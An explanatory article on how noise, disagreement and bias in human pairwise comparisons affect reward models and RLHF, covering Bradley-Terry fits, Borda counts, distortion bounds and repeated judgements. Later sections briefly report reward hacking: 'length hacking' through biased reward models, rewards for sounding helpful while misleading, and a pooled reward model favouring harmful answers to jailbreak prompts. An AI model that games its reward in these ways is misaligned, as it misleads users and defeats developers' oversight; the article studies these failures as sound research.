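Mistakes about near-ties are common, but each one loses little value because the two items are almost equally good. If developers keep whichever answer a single judge picks, the average loss in value is the gap multiplied by the chance of a wrong choice. Under Bradley-Terry, this loss is 0.09 for a gap of 0.2, peaks at 0.28 for a gap of about 1.3, and falls to 0.14 for a gap of 3. It peaks where mistakes are still fairly common and the gap is large enough for them to matter. With a constant 5% error rate, the loss grows with the gap, from 0.01 at 0.2 to 0.15 at 3.

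*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested how different errors in comparisons affect reinforcement learning. The system learned to land a simulated spacecraft from comparisons alone, and the researchers reversed about 25% of them in different ways. The table gives the final landing scores, where higher is better.

| Errors in the comparisons | Basic method | With a second network that predicts future rewards |
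|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Any comparison equally likely to be reversed | 70 | 259 |
| Errors concentrated on near-ties | 258 | 261 |

For the basic method, errors spread evenly over all comparisons ruined the training, while the same number of errors on near-ties made almost no difference. The second network eliminated the problem. A computer program generated these errors, and the task was landing a spacecraft rather than writing an answer, so the numbers may not carry over to chatbots. The results still show that an overall error rate is a poor guide to how much harm the errors will do.

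### How small differences add up

Economists traditionally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C is also indifferent between A and C. This fails if the judge cannot notice differences below some threshold. If A, B and C have values of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, the judge cannot separate A from B or B from C but prefers C to A.

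Luce's example, which Suzuki quotes, involves 401 cups of coffee and a drinker who prefers one cube of sugar to five. The first cup contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The drinker cannot taste the difference between any two neighbouring cups, but still prefers the first to the last.

A tie therefore doesn't mean two answers are equally good. If developers gave tied answers the same score, a long enough chain of ties could give the best and worst answers the same score.

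The chain can also reveal differences that a direct comparison misses. Suppose that judges compare each pair of A, B and C 30 times. They choose at random between A and B and between B and C, but always choose C over A. The expected totals are 15 wins for A, 30 for B and 45 for C, and a Bradley-Terry model puts the three in the correct order, with gaps of about 0.76. The model ranks B above A because B is expected to win half its comparisons with C and A none, even though no judge could tell A and B apart directly. The sizes of the gaps are less trustworthy. The model predicts that C beats B 68% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. The chi-squared statistic for these results is about 16, well above the threshold of 3.84, so the usual check would detect the poor fit.

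A fixed threshold makes another prediction that researchers can test without knowing any of the values. If a judge clearly prefers A to B and B to C, then A and C are more than two thresholds apart, so the judge must find any fourth answer either clearly worse than A or clearly better than C. Texts that differ in kind could easily break this rule. A judge might rank three versions of a thorough answer by their number of misspellings but be unable to rank a short, careless answer against any of them. The hesitation then comes from a difficult trade-off, which no threshold on a single scale can explain.

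### Whether judges repeat their choices

Asking judges the same question twice is one way to find out how reliable they are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ChatGPT users, who compared pairs of answers to questions from their own chat histories. In each pair, a language model had written one answer with access to personal information about the participant and the other without it. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

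Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First verdict | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences were more stable, as the psychometric curve predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the strength of the first verdict had no effect, a difference at least this unlikely would occur about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test). An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 7 points in the opposite direction to 37 points in the expected one. This interval is too narrow because it treats the 75 repeats as independent, although they came from only ten people. Researchers would need about 150 independent repeats in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference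 of this size.

These rates understate how often a single choice matches a person's stable preference, since an error in either session is enough to produce a mismatch. If a judge picks the truly preferred answer with probability p each time, the two choices agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Overall agreement of 68% then corresponds to p = 80%. The same calculation gives p = 71% for slight preferences and p = 85% for strong ones. It assumes that p is the same for every pair in a group, that participants did not remember their first answers, and that they always chose a side. But they could also answer "about the same" on the repeat, which would count as a mismatch under the researchers' definition.

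The pairs were also unusual. For each participant, a language model examined 100 candidate pairs, and the researchers kept the 15 with the most substantial differences based on personal information. The participants' inconsistency is therefore unlikely to come from nearly identical answers. But answers that differ substantially in content can still be close in value, if one gains as much from being personal as it loses from being presumptuous.

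The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent, so they tested their reward model only on 291 strong ones. It predicted 72.8% of them, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. But a model could exceed that rate. If each strong verdict matches a stable preference 85% of the time, a model that represented those preferences perfectly would predict 85% of the verdicts.

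The model's results also give a rough psychometric curve for text. The researchers ranked the pairs by how confident the model was, which depends on how far apart it scored the two answers. Subtracting their cumulative figures gives the accuracy for each quarter of the pairs:

| Pairs, by the model's confidence | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most confident quarter | 89% |
| Second quarter | 79% |
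| Third quarter | 61% |
| Least confident quarter | 63% |

People's choices were much easier to predict when the model gave the two answers very different scores. Each quarter contains only about 73 pairs, so the small reversal at the bottom means little. Participants had called one answer much better in every pair, so the low figures don't prove that those pairs were near-ties. The model's scores may not reflect what mattered to the participants.

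### What a near-tie costs

Deciding which of two very similar items is better takes a surprising number of judgements. A standard calculation asks for a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power. If the items were equally good, the test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time, and if the true win rate were p, it would find the difference 80% of the time. The number of independent judgements required is approximately

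n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For a win rate of 55%, the numerator is 1.40 and the denominator 0.05, so n is 28 squared, or about 780.

| True win rate | Bradley-Terry gap | Elo gap | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 7 | about 19,600 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 | about 780 |
| 64% | 0.58 | 100 | about 98 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 | about 29 |

When the better item's win rate is near 50%, halving its distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed to identify the better item with the same reliability. If the true win rate is 55%, the worse item will come out ahead about 13% of the time after 100 judgements.

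The number of judgements needed also depends on how judges make mistakes. If 10% of answers are random, a 55% win rate falls to 54.5%, and the test needs about 970 judgements instead of 780. If the difference is below a hard threshold for what judges can detect, they choose each item half the time, so no number of direct comparisons is enough.

A tie option can reduce the number of judgements needed, although it seems to waste some. Under Rao and Kupper's model with a threshold of 0.5, about a quarter of the verdicts on this pair are ties. The better item's share of the rest rises to 56.2%, because judges call ties when their choices would have been closest to guesses. Developers would need about 510 decisive verdicts, or 670 judgements in all, to find out which item is better. The saving would disappear if judges called ties to avoid reading both answers.

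All of these figures assume that the judgements are independent. Suppose ten people compare two chatbots on 780 prompts, judging 78 each. If each person's choices correlate with one another at even 0.05, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 77 × 0.05 = 4.85. The 780 judgements then carry about as much information as 160 independent ones, which is enough to detect a win rate of 64% but far too few for 55%.

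## What does one pooled score measure when judges disagree?

Developers usually fit one score per answer to all the judges' choices, as if a single judge had made them. If the judges value the answers differently, this pooled score measures something closer to how often an answer wins, which does not in general match how much the judges value it on average. How strongly judges prefer an answer affects the score only if it changes how consistently they choose it.

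### Ranking by the average chance of winning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, the criterion the judge applied, or a momentary lapse of attention. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to choices affected by hidden context ranks items by their Borda count, which is an item's average chance of beating another item. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

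The theorem has four conditions:

- The data are unlimited, so sampling error plays no part.
- Judges see every pair of items equally often.
- The model can give each item any score. A neural network that computes scores from text may not have this freedom.
- A finite best fit exists, or developers add a penalty on large scores to guarantee one.

No judge has to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The proof uses the earlier result that the best fit makes each item's expected wins equal its observed wins. Let S(t) be the expected number of wins, under the model, for an item with score t when it meets every item in the set once, counting a meeting with itself as half a win. S(t) rises with t, because a higher score improves the chances against every opponent. At the best fit, S(vᵢ) equals item i's observed wins plus one half. The same function applies to every item, so an item with more wins must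 have a higher score. The argument still holds with a penalty on large scores, because the penalty adds another term that rises with t.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three items and judges who never make mistakes. The 10% of judges who value B at 1 are among the 40% who value A at 0.

| Item | Judges' values | Average value | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
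| A | 10 for 60% of judges, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of judges, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2 for all judges | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

Item A has the highest average value and beats both B and C by a majority. But the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because B beats C so often. The scores are 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C.

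If A's supporters valued it at 3.1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but A's average value would fall to 1.86, the lowest of the three. So the same data are consistent with A having either the highest or the lowest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from pooled comparisons alone.

If judges choose without error, an item's Borda count is its average percentile across their rankings of all the items. It depends on the item's position in each ranking, whatever the distances between the items. If a judge's values follow a normal curve, an item gains 34 percentile points by rising from average to one standard deviation above average, but only 2 by rising from two standard deviations to three. The Borda count therefore gives little extra weight to very strong likes and dislikes.

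The researchers illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF would train the chatbot to leave them out, even though this saves the majority only a little reading and may seriously harm the minority. The researchers add that a system that followed the most extreme preferences instead could also be dangerous.

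Pooled scores rank items in the same order as their average values if judges' deviations from those averages are independent between items, have the same distribution for every item, and can be small. Ordinary errors of perception may come close to meeting these conditions. The second condition fails when judges disagree more about one item than about the others, as they do about A in the table.

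Borda counts also reward strategic voting. A's supporters prefer B to C, but voting that way helps B, A's main rival. If more than one in six of them voted for C over B instead, A would overtake B.

### The answer depends on which pairs judges see

In practice, judges see some pairs far more often than others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the fit recovers in that case. Let p be the true rate at which judges choose the first item in a pair, and q the rate that the model predicts. With unlimited data, fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimises the average of

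p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

over all pairs, with each pair weighted by how often judges saw it. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the prediction is exact and grows as the prediction gets worse. The fit is therefore the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed choice rates.

If some Bradley-Terry model matches every rate exactly, the weights don't affect the predictions for the pairs that judges saw. If no model does, the fitted model will have errors, and they will be larger on the pairs that judges rarely saw. The table applies this to the example above.

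| Pair | Judges choose the first item | Fit when all pairs are equally common | Fit when A and B meet three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 46% | 54% |
| A and C | 60% | 74% | 77% |
| B and C | 90% | 76% | 73% |

B comes first in one fit and A in the other, although no judge has changed their mind. The top item switches when judges compare A with B 1.5 times as often as they compare either with C.

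Pukdee and colleagues tested the result in a simulation. They trained a small neural network on choices that followed a Bradley-Terry model, and then on choices altered so that no Bradley-Terry model could match them but the closest fit stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to that fit in both cases, but the predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. More data brought the network closer to the best-fitting model, but it could not remove all the error in the second case because even that model did not match the choices.

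They also say that a Bradley-Terry model can match the data if the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt are drawn independently of each other. Developers therefore have reason to doubt the model when, for instance, someone has produced each chosen answer by editing the rejected one.

The choice of pairs seems to matter in real data too. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The researchers attribute part of the gap to training pairs that did not cover the differences that mattered in the test. The datasets also differ in who judged them and how, so the experiment does not isolate the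 effect of the pairs.

### How noise can change the winner

Real judges do make random errors, and these affect which item wins when people disagree. Suppose that 60% of judges value A above B by 0.2, and 40% value B above A by 2. If their values are comparable, B is better on average by 0.68:

0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.68

Suppose also that each judge follows the Bradley-Terry curve. A judge in the larger group picks A 55% of the time, and one in the smaller group picks A 12% of the time, so A's share of all choices is

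0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.38

The table shows what happens when every gap grows or shrinks relative to the noise.

| Gaps relative to the noise | Larger group picks A | Smaller group picks A | A's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as large | 50.5% | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| As above | 55.0% | 11.9% | 37.8% |
| Ten times as large | 88.1% | 0.0% | 52.8% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 60% |

A wins once the gaps are about eight times as large relative to the noise. The judges' values keep the same proportions, so the judges have become more accurate while the pooled result has moved away from the average value.

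Judges with a weak preference often pick the other item by mistake, and such mistakes become rare as the preference gets stronger, so error rates carry information about how strong the preference is. A judge who never makes mistakes gives the same verdict whether the two items differ in value by 0.2 or by 2. If all judges were like this, the pooled score would depend only on how many of them preferred each item.

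When the gaps are small compared with the noise, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, and the chance of choosing A is about 1/2 + d/4, where d is the judge's gap in A's favour. Averaging over judges gives 1/2 plus a quarter of the average gap, so the item with the higher average value is chosen more often. But more noise means that more judgements are needed to detect which item that is. With the noise in the top row, developers would need about 6,800 independent judgements to detect B's lead with the reliability used earlier, compared with about 130 in the second row.

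Errors reveal strength of preference only if their rate depends on the gap in value between the items. If 60% of judges preferred A and every judge picked the wrong item 5% of the time regardless of the gap, A would win 59% of comparisons however strong the preferences were. The model also can't distinguish a judge who cares more from one who is more careful. Suppose two groups of equal size have opposite preferences, each with a gap of 1, but one group's judgements are half as noisy. The careful group's favourite wins about 57% of comparisons.

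### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value can be lost by relying on comparisons. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value a system could have delivered to the average value it does deliver. A distortion of 2 means that users could get only half of what was possible.

They assume that every user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in value multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably choices follow values. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

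(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

even with unlimited users. Ranking by Borda count, as RLHF does when nothing limits the training, has a distortion of at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit for any method | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

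An example shows where the lower limit comes from. With β at 5, suppose that 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. A's average value is 0.20, and every other answer's is 0.08. Yet A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with each of the others, and the others win half of their comparisons with each other. A's results are therefore practically indistinguishable from the rest, so a method choosing among many such answers will probably pick one whose average value is 2.5 times lower than A's.

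RLHF can do much worse when judges see an unrepresentative set of pairs. Suppose that 97% of users value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, and the other 3% value only B, at 1. A is worth over six times as much as B on average, and users prefer A to B 71% of the time. But B beats C slightly more often than A does (3.6% against 3.2%), so if almost all comparisons involve C, the fit scores B above A. This matters because RLHF also penalises a language model for moving far from its original behaviour, which can keep it from learning to write C. If the model almost never wrote C to begin with, training mostly shifts it from A towards B.

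Gölz and colleagues use populations like this one to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The case is contrived, since judges would have to compare A with B less than 1% as often as they compare either with C. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues consider, among other things, how large rewards may become and how far the judged answers differ from those the model would write before RLHF. Haghtalab worked on both papers, and the later one's subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

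The same problem affects leaderboards that rank chatbots with a Bradley-Terry model. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked chatbot may be much less useful to the average user than another on the list, and that the ranking depends on which chatbots are compared with each other. Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

These are worst cases, and the losses may be smaller in practice. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They tested Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of options that no other mix beats on average, without using scores. For the population as a whole, this method achieves the lower limit in the table. In the worst-served group, its distortion averaged 1.28, so the best mix for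 that group would have given its members 28% more value. Serving different mixes to different groups reduced the figure to 1.08.

### What training does with random errors

Training favours answers whose scores are too high by mistake. The simplest case is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest estimated score. Suppose that the true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate is the true value plus an independent normal error. If the correlation between estimate and truth is ρ, an answer whose estimate is z standard deviations above the average has an expected true value of ρz. The expected gain is therefore

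true gain = ρ × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 answers, mₙ is 1.77.

| Correlation with the truth | Variance of the error | Gain according to the estimates | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.96 | 0.09 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| 0.70 | 1.04 | 2.52 | 1.24 |

The noisiest estimates have the largest predicted gain but the smallest true gain. To raise the correlation from 0.70 to 0.96, developers would need about twelve times as many judgements per answer. They could get the same true gain by keeping the noisy scores and sampling about 80 answers instead of 16. Independent errors make training less efficient but do not bias it.

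Full RLHF adjusts the language model instead of picking from a batch. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard result for the ideal outcome. The trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(r/λ)

where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the example where judges chose B 62% of the time, the fitted gap is 0.5. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, a penalty of λ = 1 would make it write B 62% of the time, just as judges chose it. With λ = 0.1, it would write B 99.3% of the time, and with no penalty it would always write B. A modest majority in the data can thus become near-uniformity in the chatbot, which Raheja and Pochhi discuss under the name preference collapse.

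### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers often study noise by reversing a random fraction f of the labels that record which answer won. This turns a choice rate of p into f + (1 − 2f)p. If f is 30%, average win rates of 60%, 65% and 25% become 54%, 56% and 40%. The win rates are closer together, so the items are harder to tell apart, but their order stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed.

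This fits the results of *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which tested reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 75.7% when half the labels were random, and 53.2% when all were random. The model therefore kept about three-quarters of its lead over guessing when half its labels were random. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulations that noisier labels increased the loss from choosing by the learned scores, under both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models.

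Flipping labels at random is a poor way to simulate disagreement between people, because subjective judges do not err at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a fixed share of labels at random as the standard test, intended to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". *CleanRM* (2026) argues that error rates differ from one pair to the next, and gives the example of annotators who favour an answer because they value emotional validation. These annotators are applying different criteria, which will affect their judgement of every answer that offers such validation.

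Estimates of how many labels are wrong also assume that each pair has one correct winner. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) used simulated robot tasks, so it could compare people's choices with a true reward. In two datasets, the choices contradicted that reward 55% and 60% of the time. Random choices would have contradicted it about half the time, so the people may well have been judging by something other than the reward.

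Removing doubtful pairs can improve RLHF. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports better results after training the reward model only on the HH-RLHF preferences that the paper classed as robust. Such a filter may also remove pairs on which people have different but settled preferences, and a benchmark with one correct answer per pair would not detect that loss.

### When the error favours one criterion

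An error that depends on a property of the answer has a different effect from random error. Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality, but judges overrate an answer by half a standard deviation of quality for every standard deviation of extra length. Keeping the best of n answers then changes their average length by

mₙ × (correlation between length and estimated score)

The table gives the results for 16 answers, in standard deviations.

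| Error in the estimated scores | Gain in quality | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0 |
| Random, with standard deviation 0.5 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Caused by length, with standard deviation 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| Caused by length, plus random error with standard deviation 1 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Random error and length bias of the same size reduce quality by the same amount, but only the bias makes the answers longer. Collecting more judgements removes the random error in the last row and moves the result towards the row above it. This improves quality, but it also lets the system exploit the judges' bias towards length more effectively.

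Training can go much further than picking from 16 answers, because the language model learns to write longer answers and the next round starts from there. Making an answer longer is easier than making it more accurate. Raheja and Pochhi attribute such "length hacking" to a biased reward model combined with too weak a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. They also describe a common pattern in which the estimated reward keeps rising during training while the true reward peaks and then falls. A bias can explain the fall if the favoured property becomes harmful in large amounts, as when useful detail turns into padding. Another possible cause is that training produces answers unlike any that judges compared, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the practical problems of preference data. Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because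 under the formula above more selection always brings some true gain.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when a reward model is trained on judgements made by two criteria, with no label for which one applies. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some judges had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The type of prompt usually showed which criterion the judges had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

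| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct on which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the pairs. A harmful answer that does what the user asked can score enough higher on helpfulness to outweigh its harm. The table shows what training on these rewards would encourage, but the researchers did not train a chatbot on them.

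Judges can also share a bias because they all lack the same information. *RLHS* (2025) notes that people usually rate an answer before they know how its advice turned out, which rewards a chatbot for sounding helpful even when it is misleading. The paper proposes showing evaluators a simulation of what happens next before they judge. Systems trained this way served users' underlying interests better than systems trained on immediate reactions.

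## Can the three sources of noise be told apart?

Suppose that 1,000 judges each compare answers A and B once, and 500 of them choose A. At least three different situations would produce this result:

- Every judge guesses. Each perceives one answer as better, but which one it is changes at random from one occasion to the next.
- The judges belong to two equal camps with firm and opposite preferences.
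- Nobody has a preference, but the form has no option for a tie, so everyone picks at random.

Developers would want to respond differently to each source of noise. Judges who are guessing need clearer instructions or more time, two camps may need different answers, and in the third case either answer will do. The 1,000 choices can't show which situation applies, and no number of additional choices of the same kind could, so developers need to ask the judges something else.

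### Three quantities behind one vote share

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out what each kind of judgement can reveal. They record a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1, and no strict preference as 0. If a judge could answer the same question many times with a fresh mind, these numbers would average m. A judge who always prefers A has an m of +1, and a judge who leans neither way has an m of 0. Three quantities then describe a population of judges:

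- The average direction, μ, is the mean of m over all judges.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m between judges. It is 0 if they all have the same m, and 1 if half always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- The share with no strict preference, α, is the chance that a randomly chosen judge has no strict preference when asked.

| Situation | μ | τ | α | Same judge repeats a forced choice | Verdicts with a tie option |
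|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge guesses | 0 | 0 | 0 | Half the time | Half A, half B |
| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | Always | Half A, half B |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | Half the time | All ties |

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Saravanan and colleagues prove that forced choices from anonymous judges identify only μ. If judges with no preference choose at random, A's share of the choices is (1 + μ)/2, which does not depend on τ or α. Those two can take any values from zero upwards that satisfy

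α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If A wins 70% of the choices, for example, μ is 0.4, and all of these populations fit:

| Population | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge prefers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 70% of judges always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% of judges always prefer A and 60% never have a preference | 0.24 | 0.6 |

A better statistical method would not help distinguish two populations that produce the same choices. Any method would reach each conclusion equally often for both, so it must be wrong at least half the time about one of them.

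Even μ is identifiable only if undecided judges choose at random, and Peirce and Jastrow's experiments with weights suggest they may not. If undecided judges lean one way, forced choices measure μ + cα instead, where c runs from −1 (they always pick B) to +1 (they always pick A). Suppose strict preferences are evenly divided, but 30% of judges have no preference and pick the first answer. If A always comes first, it will win 65% of the choices. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no sign of this order bias in its own judges. Developers can cancel it by randomising the order, but that does not correct for undecided judges who lean towards the longer answer.

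### What a second verdict from the same judge adds

Repeated judgements reveal the persistent disagreement. With choices recorded as +1 and −1, the chance that two choices differ is half of one minus their average product. For two different judges, the average product is μ². For two choices by the same judge it is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. Therefore

disagreement between different judges = (1 − μ²)/2

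disagreement of a judge with their own earlier choice = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves τ/2, so

τ = 2 × (disagreement between judges − disagreement within judges)

If two different judges disagree on 40% of repeats and a single judge contradicts their own earlier choice on 25%, persistent disagreement is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30. Of the 40 points of disagreement between judges, 25 would remain if each judge were compared only with themselves, and the other 15 come from stable differences between people. The favourite here wins about 72% of the choices, and each judge's chance of choosing it varies around that average with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

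The formula also works for averages over many pairs of answers, as long as both rates come from the same pairs and similar judges. Few datasets supply both. MultiPref has verdicts from four judges on each pair, which show how often judges agree with each other but not how often a judge repeats a choice. The ChatGPT users who repeated 68% of their choices were each judging answers to their own questions, so their results give only the second rate. Few people vote often enough on public voting sites to measure how consistent they are. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset from January 2024 in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. More votes from the same user on new prompts would not replace repeats, because the user's preference may differ between prompts.

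Developers also have to record who made each judgement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that much of the structure in disagreement disappears when a dataset drops its annotator identifiers. It also describes an annotator who labelled only a small part of the material, which made the disagreement look larger. The paper leaves open how much of this came from the missing labels and how much from the choice of items.

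Small samples also bias the estimate of τ. If researchers estimate μ from n choices and square it, the estimate of τ comes out too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average. With four judges per pair, the shortfall in the example would be 0.20, or two-thirds of the true value. Counting disagreements between every two judges avoids this bias, but random error remains. With 100 repeats and 500 single choices on one pair of answers, the 95% interval around 0.30 would run from about 0.12 to 0.48.

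### Whether repeats are independent

The formula assumes that a judge's second verdict depends on their stable preferences but not on the first verdict. Memory breaks this assumption. Suppose every judge guesses, but on 40% of repeats remembers the earlier choice and makes it again. Judges then disagree with one another half the time and with themselves only 30% of the time. The formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.40, although there is none.

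Waiting longer reduces the effect of memory but gives judges time to change their standards. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then did it again months later. The second time, the reader divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Both readings went through much the same sequence of functions but started it one step apart, so the changes were not random. One person labelling myths is weak evidence about judges who compare chatbot answers, but it shows how a reader can be consistent on each occasion and still disagree with an earlier reading. The formula would count such a change as inconsistency, and so underestimate how much judges differ at any one time.

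Judges who prefer the same answer can also disagree persistently. If half the judges are careful and pick A 95% of the time, while the other half are careless and pick it 55% of the time, τ is 0.16. Removing a few bad judges may not solve this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency in the PluriHarms dataset varied continuously across annotators, with no separate group of unreliable people. Researchers need each judge to compare A and B several times to find out whether anyone really prefers B.

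Saravanan and colleagues presented their work at a workshop and tested it only on synthetic data, which they generated from the constructions in their proofs. The tests therefore confirm the algebra but don't show that people behave as the model assumes. In one simulation, they tried to sort 360 pairs into those that needed more judgements, those that called for personalised answers, and those on which many judges had no preference. Each pair had 512 forced choices, up to 64 repeats and up to 64 verdicts with a tie option. They could separate all three groups only by using all three kinds of data.

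The amount of data needed is still a concern. The dividing line for persistent disagreement was 0.15, and 64 repeats leave a standard error of about 0.13, so roughly 15% of the pairs with a true value of 0.02 would be estimated above the line. The paper's formula requires about 20,000 repeats per pair for a 95% guarantee of sorting every pair correctly. That is a cautious upper limit, but sorting every pair reliably clearly takes many repeats. Estimating the average persistent disagreement over a whole dataset takes far fewer repeats per pair.

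### What a tie option adds

Repeats cannot distinguish judges who guess from judges with no preference, because both contradict themselves half the time. In the example with rates of 40% and 25%, the share with no strict preference could be anything from 0 to 50%. If it were 50%, the other half of the judges would never contradict themselves. A tie option measures this share directly, but on its own it gives no information about τ.

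*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that annotation guidelines typically excluded ties. Judges who are offered the option may not use it as intended. In one emotion dataset, annotators could mark a text as very unclear instead of labelling it, but did so in only 3,411 of 211,225 cases (1.6%). Some judges will also call ties much more readily than others.

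A judge may press a single tie button because two answers seem equally good, or because they can't weigh an accurate but long answer against a concise but wrong one. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate options for "tie" and "can't compare" would identify the share of each. They also show that repeating a question with a tie option identifies all three quantities at once and reveals whether the same people keep calling ties.

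### Why a choice among three answers reveals types of judge

Developers may want to know what kinds of judge there are, as well as whether judges differ in stable ways. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether one choice from each of infinitely many judges would be enough to identify these kinds. They assume that each judge follows the logistic rule, with personal weights on known criteria, as in the mixed logit model.

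If half the judges have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair of answers splits 50-50 whatever the weights are, so one choice between two answers is not enough to tell mild preferences from strong ones. Choosing the best of three answers reveals the difference. Suppose that a short, a medium and a long answer differ only in length, and that half the judges like length as much as the other half dislike it. In the table, each step in length changes latent value by 1 point for judges with mild preferences and by 3 points for judges with strong ones.

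| Population | Short chosen | Medium chosen | Long chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge guesses | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two camps, mild preferences | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Two camps, strong preferences | 48% | 5% | 48% |

In all three populations, any two of the answers would split the vote evenly. When all three are offered, the medium answer loses votes because it is nobody's favourite.

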